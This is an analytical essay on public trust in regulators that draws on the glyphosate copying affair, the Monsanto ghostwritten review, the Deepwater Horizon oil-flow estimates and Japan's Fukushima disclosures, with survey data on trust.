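One mouse study shows how copying could let an error through. The companies said in their application that the 2009 study had found no effects of treatment in the animals' tissues. BfR reproduced this and, in the draft it opened to public comment in April 2014, agreed that there was no increase in malignant lymphoma. In March 2015 it corrected itself, reporting lymphoma in none of the untreated mice and in one, two and five mice at the low, middle and high doses, but it called the difference statistically insignificant. Five months later it found that the increase with dose was significant.

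The last change came from a different statistical analysis. Comparing each dose group separately with the untreated animals can miss a steady rise across the groups, which a trend test is designed to detect. International guidelines recommended a test that the companies had not applied, and BfR acknowledged that it had at first relied on the companies' statistics. When it recalculated the mouse study results, it found eight significant increases in tumours, seven of which it had previously missed.

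BfR still concluded that glyphosate did not cause cancer, treating the eight increases as chance findings. Some chance increases are likely when researchers look for many kinds of tumour in several studies. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden overstate their case when they say that the disagreement with IARC can clearly be traced to the copying. BfR examined the original studies again after IARC's announcement, and it says that this review, not the copied report, was the main basis for the European decision on cancer. Regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and New Zealand reached the same conclusion as BfR. They drew on many of the same company studies, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, but it makes it unlikely that BfR's copying determined the result.

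### A safety review that Monsanto helped to write

Published research is supposed to act as a check on company studies. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto, published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that concluded Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Internal Monsanto emails came out in 2017 during a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their cancer. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

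The journal retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the emails became public. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), the current editor, Martin van den Berg, received no direct complaint until July 2025, when one came from Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes. They had found that the review was among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate, and that researchers and policy documents kept citing it without criticism after 2017.

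Most of van den Berg's reasons concerned Monsanto employees' apparent role as unnamed co-writers. He also objected that the authors had relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies to conclude that glyphosate did not cause cancer, although other studies existed. Nestle (2026), a nutrition scholar who reproduced part of the notice, lists a further concern, that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. Bayer replied that the acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto scientists for significant contributions. They had, but thanking people does not tell readers that they wrote part of the paper.

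Some toxicologists dispute the retraction. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls for the journal to reverse it. Hiding an author does not make a finding false, but it matters to anyone counting independent opinions, because a regulator that read both the company's studies and the retracted review might have thought it had two sources when it had one.

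The US Environmental Protection Agency played down the paper's importance. A spokesman told reporters that the agency had reviewed more than 6,000 studies in reaching its conclusions, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). He said the agency planned to release its next assessment of glyphosate's health risks for comment in 2026 and would not rely on the retracted article in it. The number of studies doesn't show how many of the others had authors the agency did not know about, a question raised by the emails.

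### Opening the companies' studies

European law changed during the German dispute. According to EIT Food's *Food Safety Eurobarometer*, an EU court ruled in March 2019 that EFSA had to release glyphosate studies it had withheld. Three months later the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, known as the Transparency Regulation, which took effect on 27 March 2021. According to *What you need to know about the new regulation on transparency*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, the regulation gives the public access to the studies and other information that companies submit to EFSA. It covers GM organisms, pesticides, food additives, food packaging materials and several other products. It also gave every member state a seat on EFSA's management board.

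Companies can still ask EFSA to keep some details confidential, such as manufacturing processes. The regulation also requires a company to notify EFSA when it commissions a safety study for an application. Before this requirement, a company could have left out a study whose result it disliked, and EFSA might never have known. In exceptional cases, where the evidence is seriously disputed, the European Commission can now ask EFSA to commission its own studies to verify that evidence.

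These rules would have helped with the mouse study, because outside statisticians could have rerun the calculation while the draft was open for comment. They would have helped less with the copying, because a censored version of the companies' application was already public, which let Weber and Burtscher-Schaden compare the two texts. BfR's report did not label who had written each passage, and publishing more data would not have changed that.

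There is little evidence on how the regulation has worked. Most comments on it date from its adoption or first weeks and describe hopes and fears. Food Safety News' *EU rules on risk assessment come into force reviews continue* (2021) quotes a consumer advocate who welcomed the end of secrecy but wanted independent scientists to be able to use and quote the data without asking permission. The food industry's trade association worried that competitors would benefit. The value of access also depends on whether anyone reads the studies. Few people outside industry and government have the time or training to work through thousands of pages of toxicology, though one such reader may be enough to find a mistake.

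### Trust in Britain around 2003

British surveys on GM food show how people regarded a regulator when they had no accident to judge it by, although mad cow disease was a recent memory. Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low* describes interviews that the polling company MORI carried out in July 2002 for the University of East Anglia. On GM food, 31% trusted the government to tell the truth, and 52% thought it distorted facts in its favour. While 67% trusted university scientists on the subject, 37% trusted scientists working for the government. In the full sample, which also covered other risks, 60% agreed that funders' interests often put scientists' independence at risk.

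MORI interviewed 1,363 people in the summer of 2003, just after a government-sponsored national debate on GM crops. Ipsos' *GM Food* compares their answers with those of the 296 people who answered the GM questions a year earlier.

| Statement | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the government adequately regulates GM food: agree | 20% | 19% |
| Confident that the government adequately regulates GM food: disagree | 41% | 55% |
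| GM food needs regulators separate from industry: agree | 65% | 80% |
| GM food needs regulators separate from government: agree | 59% | 79% |

Confidence in the government's regulation hardly changed, but many people who had been undecided now rejected the statement. Distrust was also more common than opposition to GM food itself. Only 36% opposed the food in 2003, so at least 19% of the sample doubted the regulation without opposing the food. Respondents also distinguished between official bodies. When asked who should help make decisions about GM food, 84% chose the Food Standards Agency and 62% the national government. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* drew on both surveys and argued that scepticism was replacing deference to official judgements. The wish for separate regulators fits both that argument and the idea of critical trust.

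None of this shows that reliance on company studies caused the distrust. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, used three sets of British data to ask whether trust in the regulation of GM food led people to accept the food or resulted from their acceptance. They concluded that trust was more an expression of acceptance than a cause of it. This fits the role prior attitudes may have played in their earlier study of GM food. On this account, a regulator that stopped using company data would have won over few people who already disliked GM food.

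### European surveys up to 2025

The EU periodically asks people in all its member states whom they trust for information on food risks. In 2019, 60% trusted national authorities and 58% trusted EU institutions. EFSA's *Europeans on today's food issues* describes these figures as in line with 2010. Both were about two-thirds in 2022. By spring 2025 they had reached 70% and 69%, according to the European Commission's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), which reports interviews with 26,370 people.

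Trust rose after the Transparency Regulation took effect, but the regulation is probably not the main reason. Between 2022 and 2025, trust in national authorities and trust in the food industry each rose by four percentage points. Trust in farmers rose by eight, though the regulation did nothing to make farmers more open. A general improvement in people's view of the food system would explain this pattern better. Few people are likely to have heard of the regulation anyway.

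The surveys show that people care who pays for research. In 2025, 84% trusted scientists at universities and publicly funded institutes, compared with 66% for scientists at industrial or privately funded ones. Trust in privately funded scientists was lowest in the EU in Germany, at 47%, followed by Sweden, at 55%. The BfR affair may not explain the German figure, since Sweden had no such scandal and the question was about industry's scientists, not the officials who had copied from them.

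No survey appears to connect the copying affair with a change in trust. The European questions cover "national authorities" in general and do not mention BfR. The newspaper stories of September 2017 and the plagiarism study of January 2019 both came in the nine-year gap between the surveys of 2010 and 2019, so the surveys would not show a sharp fall in trust followed by a recovery. The 2025 interviews ended months before the journal retracted the Monsanto review. Any lasting damage across Europe was too small to stop the overall figures from rising, but many Germans who followed the story could have lost trust in BfR without changing the European average.

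## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: how much oil was leaking

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on the evening of 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Officials had hours to check what BP, the oil company that owned the well, told them, whereas pesticide regulators have months or years. The well lay under about 5,000 feet of water, and BP sent down the robot submarines that searched for leaks. It did not manage to cap the well until 15 July. For most of the first five weeks, the government's public figure for the leak was less than a tenth of the rate it later calculated.

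The Coast Guard led the government's response, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) gave it scientific advice. The industry's safety regulator was a separate agency, the Minerals Management Service, which also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue. The government broke up the agency after the spill, which separated these roles. The dispute over how much oil was leaking is therefore mainly evidence about trust in the officials who respond to an accident, not in the regulator that failed to prevent it.

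### From 1,000 barrels a day to 60,000

On 23 April Rear Admiral Mary Landry, the senior federal official on the scene, told CBS News that no oil was coming from the wellhead or from the riser, the long pipe that had connected the well to the rig. BP's robots had found nothing near the wellhead, but nobody had yet inspected the riser. Over the next day the robots followed it along the seabed and found two leaks. The Coast Guard and BP then announced that up to 1,000 barrels a day were escaping. (A barrel is 42 US gallons, or about 159 litres.)

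*The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, gives the fullest account of these figures. It concludes that the 1,000 figure apparently came from BP, without supporting documents. Landry called the figure very rough, according to notes on the briefing in *Per Admiral Landry* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2010). Officials therefore repeated it with a warning about its precision, but without explaining its source or method.

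The next figure, 5,000 barrels a day, came from a NOAA scientist, though people often describe it as another BP number that the government passed on. Landry announced it on 28 April over BP's objections. Petroleum News reported that BP's chief operating officer for exploration and production, Doug Suttles, said he thought 1,000 was accurate. When reporters asked Landry again, she kept to NOAA's estimate. The next day Suttles conceded that the leak could be that large, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP says oil leak in gulf could be 5,000 b/d*.

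| Announced in 2010 | Barrels of oil a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently BP, with no method given |
| 28 April | 5,000 | A NOAA scientist's judgement of how fast oil was leaving the riser |
| 27 May | 12,000–19,000, possibly 25,000 | Aerial imaging, video, and the amount BP was collecting |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | Several experts' estimates from video, pooled |
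| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | Pressure readings, video and acoustic measurements |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings as the well closed, and modelling |

Scientists made the August estimate by measuring the pressure inside the cap just before BP shut it, which gave a flow of about 53,000 barrels a day, plus or minus 10%. Pressure in the underground reservoir had fallen during the spill, so they worked backwards to a higher flow at the start. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well* put the total at 4.9 million barrels, of which BP had captured about 800,000 before they reached the sea. A peer-reviewed report kept the same total the following March. In 2015 a federal judge, after hearing BP argue for a lower figure, put the total at 4.0 million barrels. That would average about 46,000 barrels a day,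 nine times the figure that stood for most of May.

### How the 5,000 figure arose

The NOAA scientist sent his estimate to Landry's scientific adviser on 26 April in an unsolicited one-page document. He assumed that a mixture of half oil and half gas was leaving a round opening 40 centimetres across at 15 centimetres a second. The area of the opening is π × 0.2², or 0.126 square metres. Multiplying by the speed gives 0.0189 cubic metres a second, which is about 10,200 barrels a day of oil and gas, or 5,100 of oil.

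The estimate depends directly on the speed, which he had judged by eye. He wrote that the speed might be from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which would give between 2,400 and 10,200 barrels of oil. He did not explain why he chose 15. He also left out the second leak, at a kink in the riser near the well. He told Landry's adviser that the flow might exceed 10,000 barrels, and called the 5,000 figure very rough. He wanted to warn officials that the leak was several times larger than 1,000 barrels.

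Even the NOAA scientist's highest estimate of the flow speed was far too low. On 31 May a team from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution measured the flow with acoustic instruments, and later calculated that 40,700 barrels of oil a day were leaving the end of the riser. Using the scientist's figures for the size of the opening and the share of oil in the flow, that would require a speed of about 120 centimetres a second. The commission's staff criticised the government for treating such a rough number casually and then leaving it in place for a month. They did not blame the scientist, since he had stated his assumptions.

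Officials also gave the public a different account of where the number came from. Landry cited aerial surveys and the path of the slick. Three weeks later NOAA's director, Jane Lubchenco, said it was based on an international formula for judging oil slicks, according to Lincoln Daily News (2010). The scientist had estimated that 10,000 barrels were floating on the surface. Doubling this for evaporation and dispersal, then dividing by four days, would also give 5,000 a day. But he did not make that calculation in his document, where he called such estimates highly unreliable. If officials had published it, other scientists could have seen at once how much the estimate depended on the speed.

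### Outside estimates

The first outside estimates were based on pictures of the slick. On 27 April, when the official figure was still 1,000 barrels a day, John Amos of SkyTruth, a group that uses satellite images to study environmental damage, published an estimate of 5,000 to 20,000. He calculated the lower number from the slick's area and a thickness of one micron, which he took to be the thinnest visible layer of oil. BP had said that 3% of the slick was much thicker, about 100 microns. Including this thicker oil raises the average thickness to about four microns and the estimate to 20,000.

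Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer at Florida State University, estimated 26,500 barrels a day on 1 May. He took the colour of the oil in each part of the slick from a Coast Guard map and converted it to thickness with an established method called the Bonn Convention. Both men assumed that none of the oil had burned, evaporated or stayed underwater, which made their estimates low. Experts consider surface appearance a poor guide to the size of large spills, so neither estimate was strong evidence. But both scientists explained their calculations, and SkyTruth's *BP / Gulf Oil Spill* (2010) complained that officials had not publicly explained how they reached any of their own estimates.

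Better evidence arrived on 12 May, when BP released thirty seconds of video showing the end of the riser. Within a day three scientists had made new estimates:

- Timothy Crone, a marine geophysicist at Columbia University, compared changes in brightness at two points in the plume, one downstream of the other. The time a pattern takes to travel between them gives the speed. He estimated 50,000 to 100,000 barrels a day of oil and gas.
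- Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, used a computer program to follow individual billows across the screen. He calculated about 72,000 barrels, give or take 20%.
- Eugene Chiang, an astrophysicist at Berkeley, worked out the speed from the angle of the plume and the rate at which oil rises through seawater. He estimated 20,000 to 100,000 barrels, with the low figure allowing for a smaller pipe inside the riser.

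If half the mixture was oil, these estimates become 25,000 to 50,000 barrels of oil a day for Crone, about 36,000 for Wereley and 10,000 to 50,000 for Chiang. The Woods Hole figure for the same opening falls within all three ranges. After BP released video of the second leak, Wereley raised his total to about 50,000 barrels of oil a day, close to the government's eventual estimate.

This is the clearest evidence of the harm secrecy did. The NOAA scientist had also based his figure on seeing oil leave the pipe, but people who knew how to measure its speed needed only a day with a poor video to show that his figure was far too low. BP responded that the flow could not be estimated accurately. It had approached Woods Hole on 1 May about work that would have included measuring the flow, then cancelled, saying it needed to concentrate on a containment dome. The Woods Hole team took its measurements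 a month later, with the Coast Guard's help.

By 20 May the official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day was plainly too low. BP said a tube it had inserted in the riser was collecting that much on its own, while live video showed more oil pouring out beside it, according to PBS's *BP Under Pressure on Oil Spill Size*.

The government had just set up a Flow Rate Technical Group of federal and university scientists, including Wereley. BP's only role was to supply raw data, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* (2010). This came close to an independent check, although the scientists still needed BP's video. Yet the group's estimate of 27 May was less than half the true flow. One team had measured oil on the surface, which misses oil that stays in deep water. The video team's range of 12,000 to 25,000 barrels a day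 included only minimum estimates, as the announcement acknowledged. Some members of that team had also calculated maximums above 50,000, but the government did not release them. The group explained that too much remained unknown to set a reliable upper limit.

On 10 June the government released Woods Hole's first estimate of the combined flow of oil and gas, 0.12 to 0.23 cubic metres a second. That is roughly 65,000 to 125,000 barrels a day. The commission's staff thought journalists overlooked the estimate because of the unfamiliar units. The official estimate reached 60,000 barrels a day only after a team led by Energy Secretary Steven Chu had BP install a pressure sensor above the well.

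### The worst case the government did not publish

While officials told the public that 5,000 barrels a day were leaking, they were planning for a much larger spill. BP's drilling application had put the worst case at 162,000 barrels a day, which a senior official considered too high to be credible. On 23 April the Coast Guard and NOAA received a new range of 64,000 to 110,000, which appeared in an internal Coast Guard report and on a whiteboard in NOAA's Seattle office. By early May BP had lowered its worst case to 60,000. Officials repeatedly told reporters that they were preparing for the worst, but did not give the figure they were using.

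Interviewees told commission staff that NOAA had asked the White House budget office for permission to publish its long-term worst-case models, and that the office had refused. The budget office later said its concerns had been about the modelling. If the interviewees were right, political officials withheld a scientific agency's work while the agency's weakest estimate remained the official one.

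Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral who commanded the national response, replied that responders "never, at any point, relied on" the low figures, according to Science News' *Poor initial Gulf spill numbers did 'not impact' response*. The commission's staff could not conclude that the figures had harmed the clean-up, but thought the figures might have hindered efforts to contain the oil at the wellhead. Allen's reply defends the officials' competence better than their candour, because if they had a more useful number, the public could reasonably ask why they kept quoting 5,000.

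The administration also pointed out that Allen and Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had said publicly in early May that the flow could reach 100,000 barrels a day. This is a fair answer to the claim that the government hid the danger completely. But Allen and Salazar were describing what might happen if the equipment on the wellhead failed. A resident who heard both that figure and the official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day would have thought the leak could become twenty times worse, when oil was already leaking at more than half the 100,000-barrel rate.

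BP knew that the leak might be much larger than 5,000 barrels a day. On 4 May it told members of Congress that its maximum estimate was 60,000 and its middle estimate was 40,000. In November 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, including obstruction of Congress for misleading a House committee about the flow. It also agreed to pay $525 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors by reporting 5,000 barrels a day when its own data pointed to far more. That figure was a government estimate, which BP had disputed as too high before using it itself. The penalties do not prove that everyone involved lied, and in 2015 a jury acquitted David Rainey, a former BP executive, of making false statements to investigators about his flow estimates.

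### The August report on the remaining oil

On 4 August, three weeks after BP had capped the well, the government published an "oil budget" dividing the spilled oil into seven categories.

| Category | Share of the oil |
|---|---|
| Recovered at the well | 17% |
| Burned | 5% |
| Skimmed | 3% |
| Dispersed by chemicals | 8% |
| Dispersed naturally | 16% |
| Evaporated or dissolved | 25% |
| Everything else | 26% |

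Carol Browner, President Obama's adviser on energy and climate, told television viewers that more than three-quarters of the oil was gone. She was counting every category except the last as gone, including oil that had broken into tiny droplets and might still be in the water. Lubchenco said the same day that at least half was gone. Both described the work as peer-reviewed, but scientists the government had listed as contributors said they had helped with a tool for clean-up crews and had not reviewed a public report.

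The crews had used that tool to judge how much oil they could still skim or burn, and it did not measure how fast bacteria were breaking down the rest. Only the 17% recovered at the well came from direct measurement, and the government did not publish the formulas behind the other figures or any margins of error. The figures could overstate or understate how much oil was left, because some of the "dispersed" oil was still in the sea and some of the "remaining" oil had probably decayed. Later estimates of the speed of decay differed. Researchers at the University of Georgia and their colleagues estimated that 70–79% of the oil that had entered the Gulf was still there, and other scientists criticised them for relying on too little data.

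Officials could not blame BP for this message because BP had not supplied it. Like the British assurances about beef, the message reached the public without its caveats.

### What polls can show about trust

The commission's staff wrote that the low flow figures and the August report had undermined public confidence by making the government seem either not fully competent or not fully candid. This judgement is plausible, and the staff had interviewed many of the people involved, but their paper gives no survey evidence for it.

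General trust in government did not clearly fall. The day before the explosion, NPR's *Majority Of Respondents Don't Trust Washington* (2010) reported a Pew survey in which 22% of Americans trusted the government all or most of the time. iMediaEthics (2010) lists later polls with similar wording that put the figure at 25% of adults in early September and 21% of registered voters. But trust had little room to fall, and the question was not about NOAA or the Coast Guard.

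Three surveys directly compared the federal government with BP. *Americans Critical of Oil Spill Response; Keeping Close Tabs* (Morales, 2010) reports a Gallup poll of 1,049 adults in late May. *News Media Trusted for Information on Oil Leak* (Pew Research Center, 2010) reports interviews with 1,002 adults in early June. *The Social Impact of the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Ulrich, 2011) analyses telephone interviews with 2,023 residents of coastal Louisiana and Florida from late July to the end of September.

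| Survey and question | Federal government | BP |
|---|---|---|
| Morales, national: response "very poor" | 21% | 39% |
| Pew Research Center, national: at least some trust in its information about the leak | 51% | 39% |
| Ulrich, Gulf residents: response only fair or poor | 77% | 69% |

Nationally, the government did better than BP on both questions. Among Gulf residents it did slightly worse than BP, whereas people living near Three Mile Island rated the company far below the regulator. But Ulrich's question covered the whole response, including compensation and protecting the coast. On information, 18% of residents trusted BP and 52% trusted scientists. Ulrich gives no matching figure for the government.

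Party loyalty also affected the answers. In the Pew poll, 66% of Democrats had at least some trust in the government's information, compared with 45% of Republicans, while Republicans trusted BP more than Democrats did. Many Gulf residents depended on the oil industry, and Obama had suspended some offshore drilling. All of these factors could have lowered the government's local ratings even if its first flow estimate had been correct.

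Changes in opinion when the government raised its estimate are better evidence of the flow figures' effect. Between 27 May and 15 June, the official estimate rose from 5,000 barrels a day to as much as 60,000. In national polls just before and just after, the share who rated the Obama administration's response excellent or good barely changed, from 31% to 33%. The share who rated it poor rose from 26% to 35%, but the share with no opinion fell by almost as much. BP's attempts to plug the well also failed during those weeks, so this modest worsening may have had little to do with the flow figures.

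Public opinion of the response improved once the oil stopped. Approval of Obama's handling of the spill rose from 45% in June to 50% in August, and approval of BP's rose from 15% to 33%, according to CBS News' *Americans Still Afraid to Eat Seafood, Poll Says*. The reassuring August report may have helped, but many people remained unconvinced. In a poll taken ten days after the report's release, 44% thought the damage was worse than they had expected and 22% thought it was less bad (Gallup, 2010).

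Distrust lasted longer on the coast. A study by Cope and colleagues, summarised in *Oil Spills and Human Health*, surveyed residents in October 2010 and on each anniversary of the explosion for three years. Distrust of BP and the federal government was similarly high at the start and did not clearly rise or fall, while distrust of state government was lower. The first interviews came six months after the explosion, so the study can't show how much of the distrust was new. Many residents had distrusted the government since Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to Facing South's *Gulf Coast restoration task force hearing showcases residents' distrust* (2011). At the task force hearing, some Louisianans said they would not feed Gulf seafood to their families.

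### Doubts about seafood that passed its tests

Officials had much better evidence about seafood safety than about the flow of oil. By 2 June NOAA had closed 37% of federal waters in the Gulf to fishing. Before an area that had contained oil could reopen, its seafood had to pass a smell and taste test by trained assessors, then a chemical analysis. Officials tested thousands of samples and reported none near the level considered harmful, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Rebuilding an Appetite for Gulf Seafood after Deepwater Horizon*. Even so, in the August poll of 1,007 adults reported by CBS News, 54% were not confident that seafood from the affected areas was safe.

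The University of Minnesota repeatedly asked Americans whether they were eating less seafood because of the spill. In May, 53.1% said they were, and the figure stayed just above 50% until August. It was 45.2% in September and 48.3% in November. Avoidance was already high in May, when the official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day for almost the whole month. It didn't increase in June or July, as it should have if the rising flow estimates had destroyed people's faith in official assurances about food. People who trusted NOAA could still have avoided shrimp from the area because they saw the oil leaking on the evening news.

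Officials gave residents some reasons for doubt. The safety limits assumed that a person ate one portion of shrimp a week, about four jumbo shrimp, which many people on the coast thought absurdly low. Measured contamination was hundreds or thousands of times below the limits, so assuming a larger portion would not have changed the result. Before one reopening of more than 5,000 square miles, NOAA had analysed only 12 samples of shrimp. When commission staff asked how it chose the number of animals to collect, it cited unspecified "statistical considerations". Publishing the sampling method would have let critics check whether there were enough samples. Gulf residents also had no independent watchdog like the citizen councils created in Alaska after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill.

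For months, residents had to report seafood they thought was contaminated to a hotline run by BP. Sometimes nobody came, and the seafood spoiled before anyone could test it. Louisiana did not open its own hotline until September, and officials admitted that the delay had made public doubts worse. Johns Hopkins Center for Livable Future's *After the Gulf Oil Spill* (2019) reports that only 28 of 315 newspaper articles about seafood safety told readers how to reduce any risk, while government officials mostly offered reassurance.

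Better testing might not have persuaded everyone. Sandman (2012), a risk communication consultant, discussed a survey in which 30% of Americans still mistrusted Gulf seafood two years after the explosion. He suggested that many of them were angry with BP and unconsciously wanted the seafood to be unsafe, because that would confirm the spill had been a disaster. If he is right, some of the doubt polls recorded about official safety tests came from anger at the company.

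## Fukushima, 2011: a discredited regulator and its replacement

The United States broke up its offshore drilling regulator after the Gulf spill, and Japan abolished its nuclear safety agency after a worse accident the following year. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the north-east coast cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted over the next few days. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did not acknowledge the meltdowns until May. The regulator had said on the second day that a meltdown was possible, but then stopped using the word.

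### A safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

The regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2010, the government planned to raise nuclear power's share of generating capacity from 26% to nearly 50% by 2030 (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013, *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures*). NISA answered to a minister responsible for both promotion and safety, and its officials could expect to return to other posts in the ministry.

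The cabinet, parliament, a private foundation and TEPCO each set up an investigation. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the four reports, describes how each sponsor suspected the others of bias, though the investigators largely agreed on the main problems. Parliament's commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people, reached the harshest conclusion. In July 2012 it called the accident man-made and blamed it on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO".

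The commission used "collusion" to mean that regulators had let the companies delay or weaken safety rules, not that they had taken bribes. NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, yet NISA never made the company act and never told the public. Regulators had also told power companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all electricity, and had then asked the companies to write the justification. German officials later copied a company's reasoning into their glyphosate report, whereas the Japanese regulators had asked companies to write the reasoning for them. The commission called this regulatory capture and thought it had happened partly because the companies knew so much more than the officials.

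Although any ignored warning can look decisive in hindsight, TEPCO itself conceded in October 2012 that it could have avoided the crisis. Its own investigators had earlier blamed a tsunami larger than anyone had expected.

In July 2011 Chubu Electric, another power company, revealed that NISA had asked it to fill seats at a 2007 public meeting about its Hamaoka plant and to arrange for residents to ask favourable questions. Chubu said it had refused to plant the questions.

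### How officials stopped saying "meltdown"

On the afternoon of 12 March, Koichiro Nakamura, a senior NISA official, correctly told reporters that the fuel in reactor 1 might be melting. According to the cabinet's investigators, the statement alarmed people in the prime minister's office, who had not known it was coming. NISA's head told Nakamura to be careful and to clear announcements with that office first. By late evening a different official was briefing the press, and NISA's later spokesmen talked about damage to the fuel without saying that it had melted.

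The next day the government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, said that a meltdown was possible and that officials were acting on that assumption, so what happened does not amount to a government ban on the word. The prime minister's office wanted to hear news before reporters did, and a cautious agency seems to have responded by saying less.

TEPCO did ban the word "meltdown". On the evening of 14 March, its vice-president, Sakae Muto, was answering reporters' questions when a press officer handed him a note with several words on it, including "meltdown". The press officer whispered that, on instructions from the prime minister's office, he should not use them. The message came from TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu.

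The public learned of this only in June 2016, from lawyers TEPCO had hired to investigate. The lawyers thought somebody in the prime minister's office had probably made such a request, but they had not interviewed Edano or the former prime minister, Naoto Kan, who both denied it. A later joint inquiry by TEPCO and Niigata prefecture found no such order from the government. The prime minister's office had rebuked Shimizu on 13 March because TEPCO had released a photograph of an explosion without telling it. He may have gone further than anyone had asked in order to avoid a second rebuke.

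TEPCO's emergency manual gave it grounds to declare a meltdown by 14 March 2011. The manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of a reactor's core, and radiation readings by that date indicated damage of about 55% in reactor 1 and 30% in reactor 3. For years the company told investigators from Niigata that it had no definition of a meltdown. It admitted in February 2016 that the manual contained one, and that June its president apologised for what he accepted was a cover-up.

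NISA formed its own correct judgement within a day but then abandoned it, and its language came to match the operator's. This mistake differed from the one at Three Mile Island, where inspectors misjudged the state of the core.

### The radiation forecasts

The government also had information of its own that it did not share. One computer system was supposed to estimate how much radioactivity a damaged plant was releasing, and a second, called SPEEDI, used that estimate to forecast where the wind would carry it. The first system failed during the accident, so officials ran SPEEDI with an assumed rate of release. The results could show the direction of the plume but not how dangerous it was.

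The Japanese authorities published no forecast of the radioactive plume until 23 March and held back most of the results until late April or May, although the education ministry had begun passing forecasts to the American military on 14 March. Meanwhile, many people from the town of Namie had fled north-west to a district under the plume and spent several days there.

The investigators disagreed about how much the delay mattered. The cabinet's committee thought even rough forecasts could have helped towns choose better routes and times for leaving. Parliament's commission thought the forecasts were too unreliable to guide the first evacuations, and in 2014 the new regulator decided not to use SPEEDI for that purpose. Whichever view is right, the Namie residents had reason to resent learning in spring that the government had a map in March, which it had withheld without TEPCO's involvement.

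Parliament's commission also surveyed evacuees, and 10,633 replied. In the town next to the plant, only about 20% of respondents had known there was an accident when the government ordered the first evacuation that night. This figure doesn't directly measure trust, but it helps explain the anger the commission heard at its public meetings.

### What the surveys measured

The psychologist Hirotada Hirose happened to have surveyed trust six months before the accident, so the answers he got to the same questions afterwards can be compared with a baseline. *Public View of Nuclear Energy Today* (2019), from ERIA, an economic research institute in Jakarta, describes the design. On four occasions, interviewers questioned 1,200 people across Japan, six in each of 200 places. Respondents named the source of information about disasters that they trusted most and the one they trusted least. The figures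 below also appear in Hirose's slides for the government's Atomic Energy Commission, *原子力発電をめぐる世論の変化* (広瀬, 2013).

| Source of information on disasters | Sept 2010 | June 2011 | March 2012 | March 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local governments: trusted most | 32.5% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 19.0% |
| National government: trusted most | 20.9% | 10.6% | 13.9% | 18.9% |
| Local governments: trusted least | 3.9% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
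| National government: trusted least | 22.7% | 59.2% | 46.1% | 32.7% |

The share of people choosing local governments in the first row halved within a year, but trust in them may have fallen less than that. People could choose only one source, so someone who switched to television news may have trusted their local government as much as before. Fewer people than in 2010 also named local governments as the source they trusted least. The national government clearly lost trust, but it had regained much of it two years after the accident. By then voters had also replaced the party in power, so the recovery may owe more to the election than to anything officials did about nuclear safety.

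Neither the survey nor the best-known international poll included a question about NISA. Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012) reports telephone interviews with 700 adults in March and April 2012. It found that 80% disapproved of how the government had handled the Fukushima plant, up from 69% a year earlier, and 88% disapproved of TEPCO's handling. Only 12% thought the national government was having a good influence on the country, compared with 50% in 2007. This disapproval did not extend to every part of the state, as 89% thought the armed forces, which had led much of the rescue work, were having a good influence.

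The Pew results also show that opinion of nuclear power changed slowly. In the weeks after the accident 44% wanted Japan to rely on it less, and a year later 70% did. 北田 (2013), in *継続調査でみる原子力発電に対する世論*, found a similar delay in opinion polls going back thirty years. The share wanting to abolish or reduce nuclear power had long been 20–30% and reached 70% only four to six months after the accident. The explosions alone can't explain that timing. By then people had learned about the meltdowns and the forecasts, but they had also heard a great deal about renewable energy and seen the country manage with fewer reactors.

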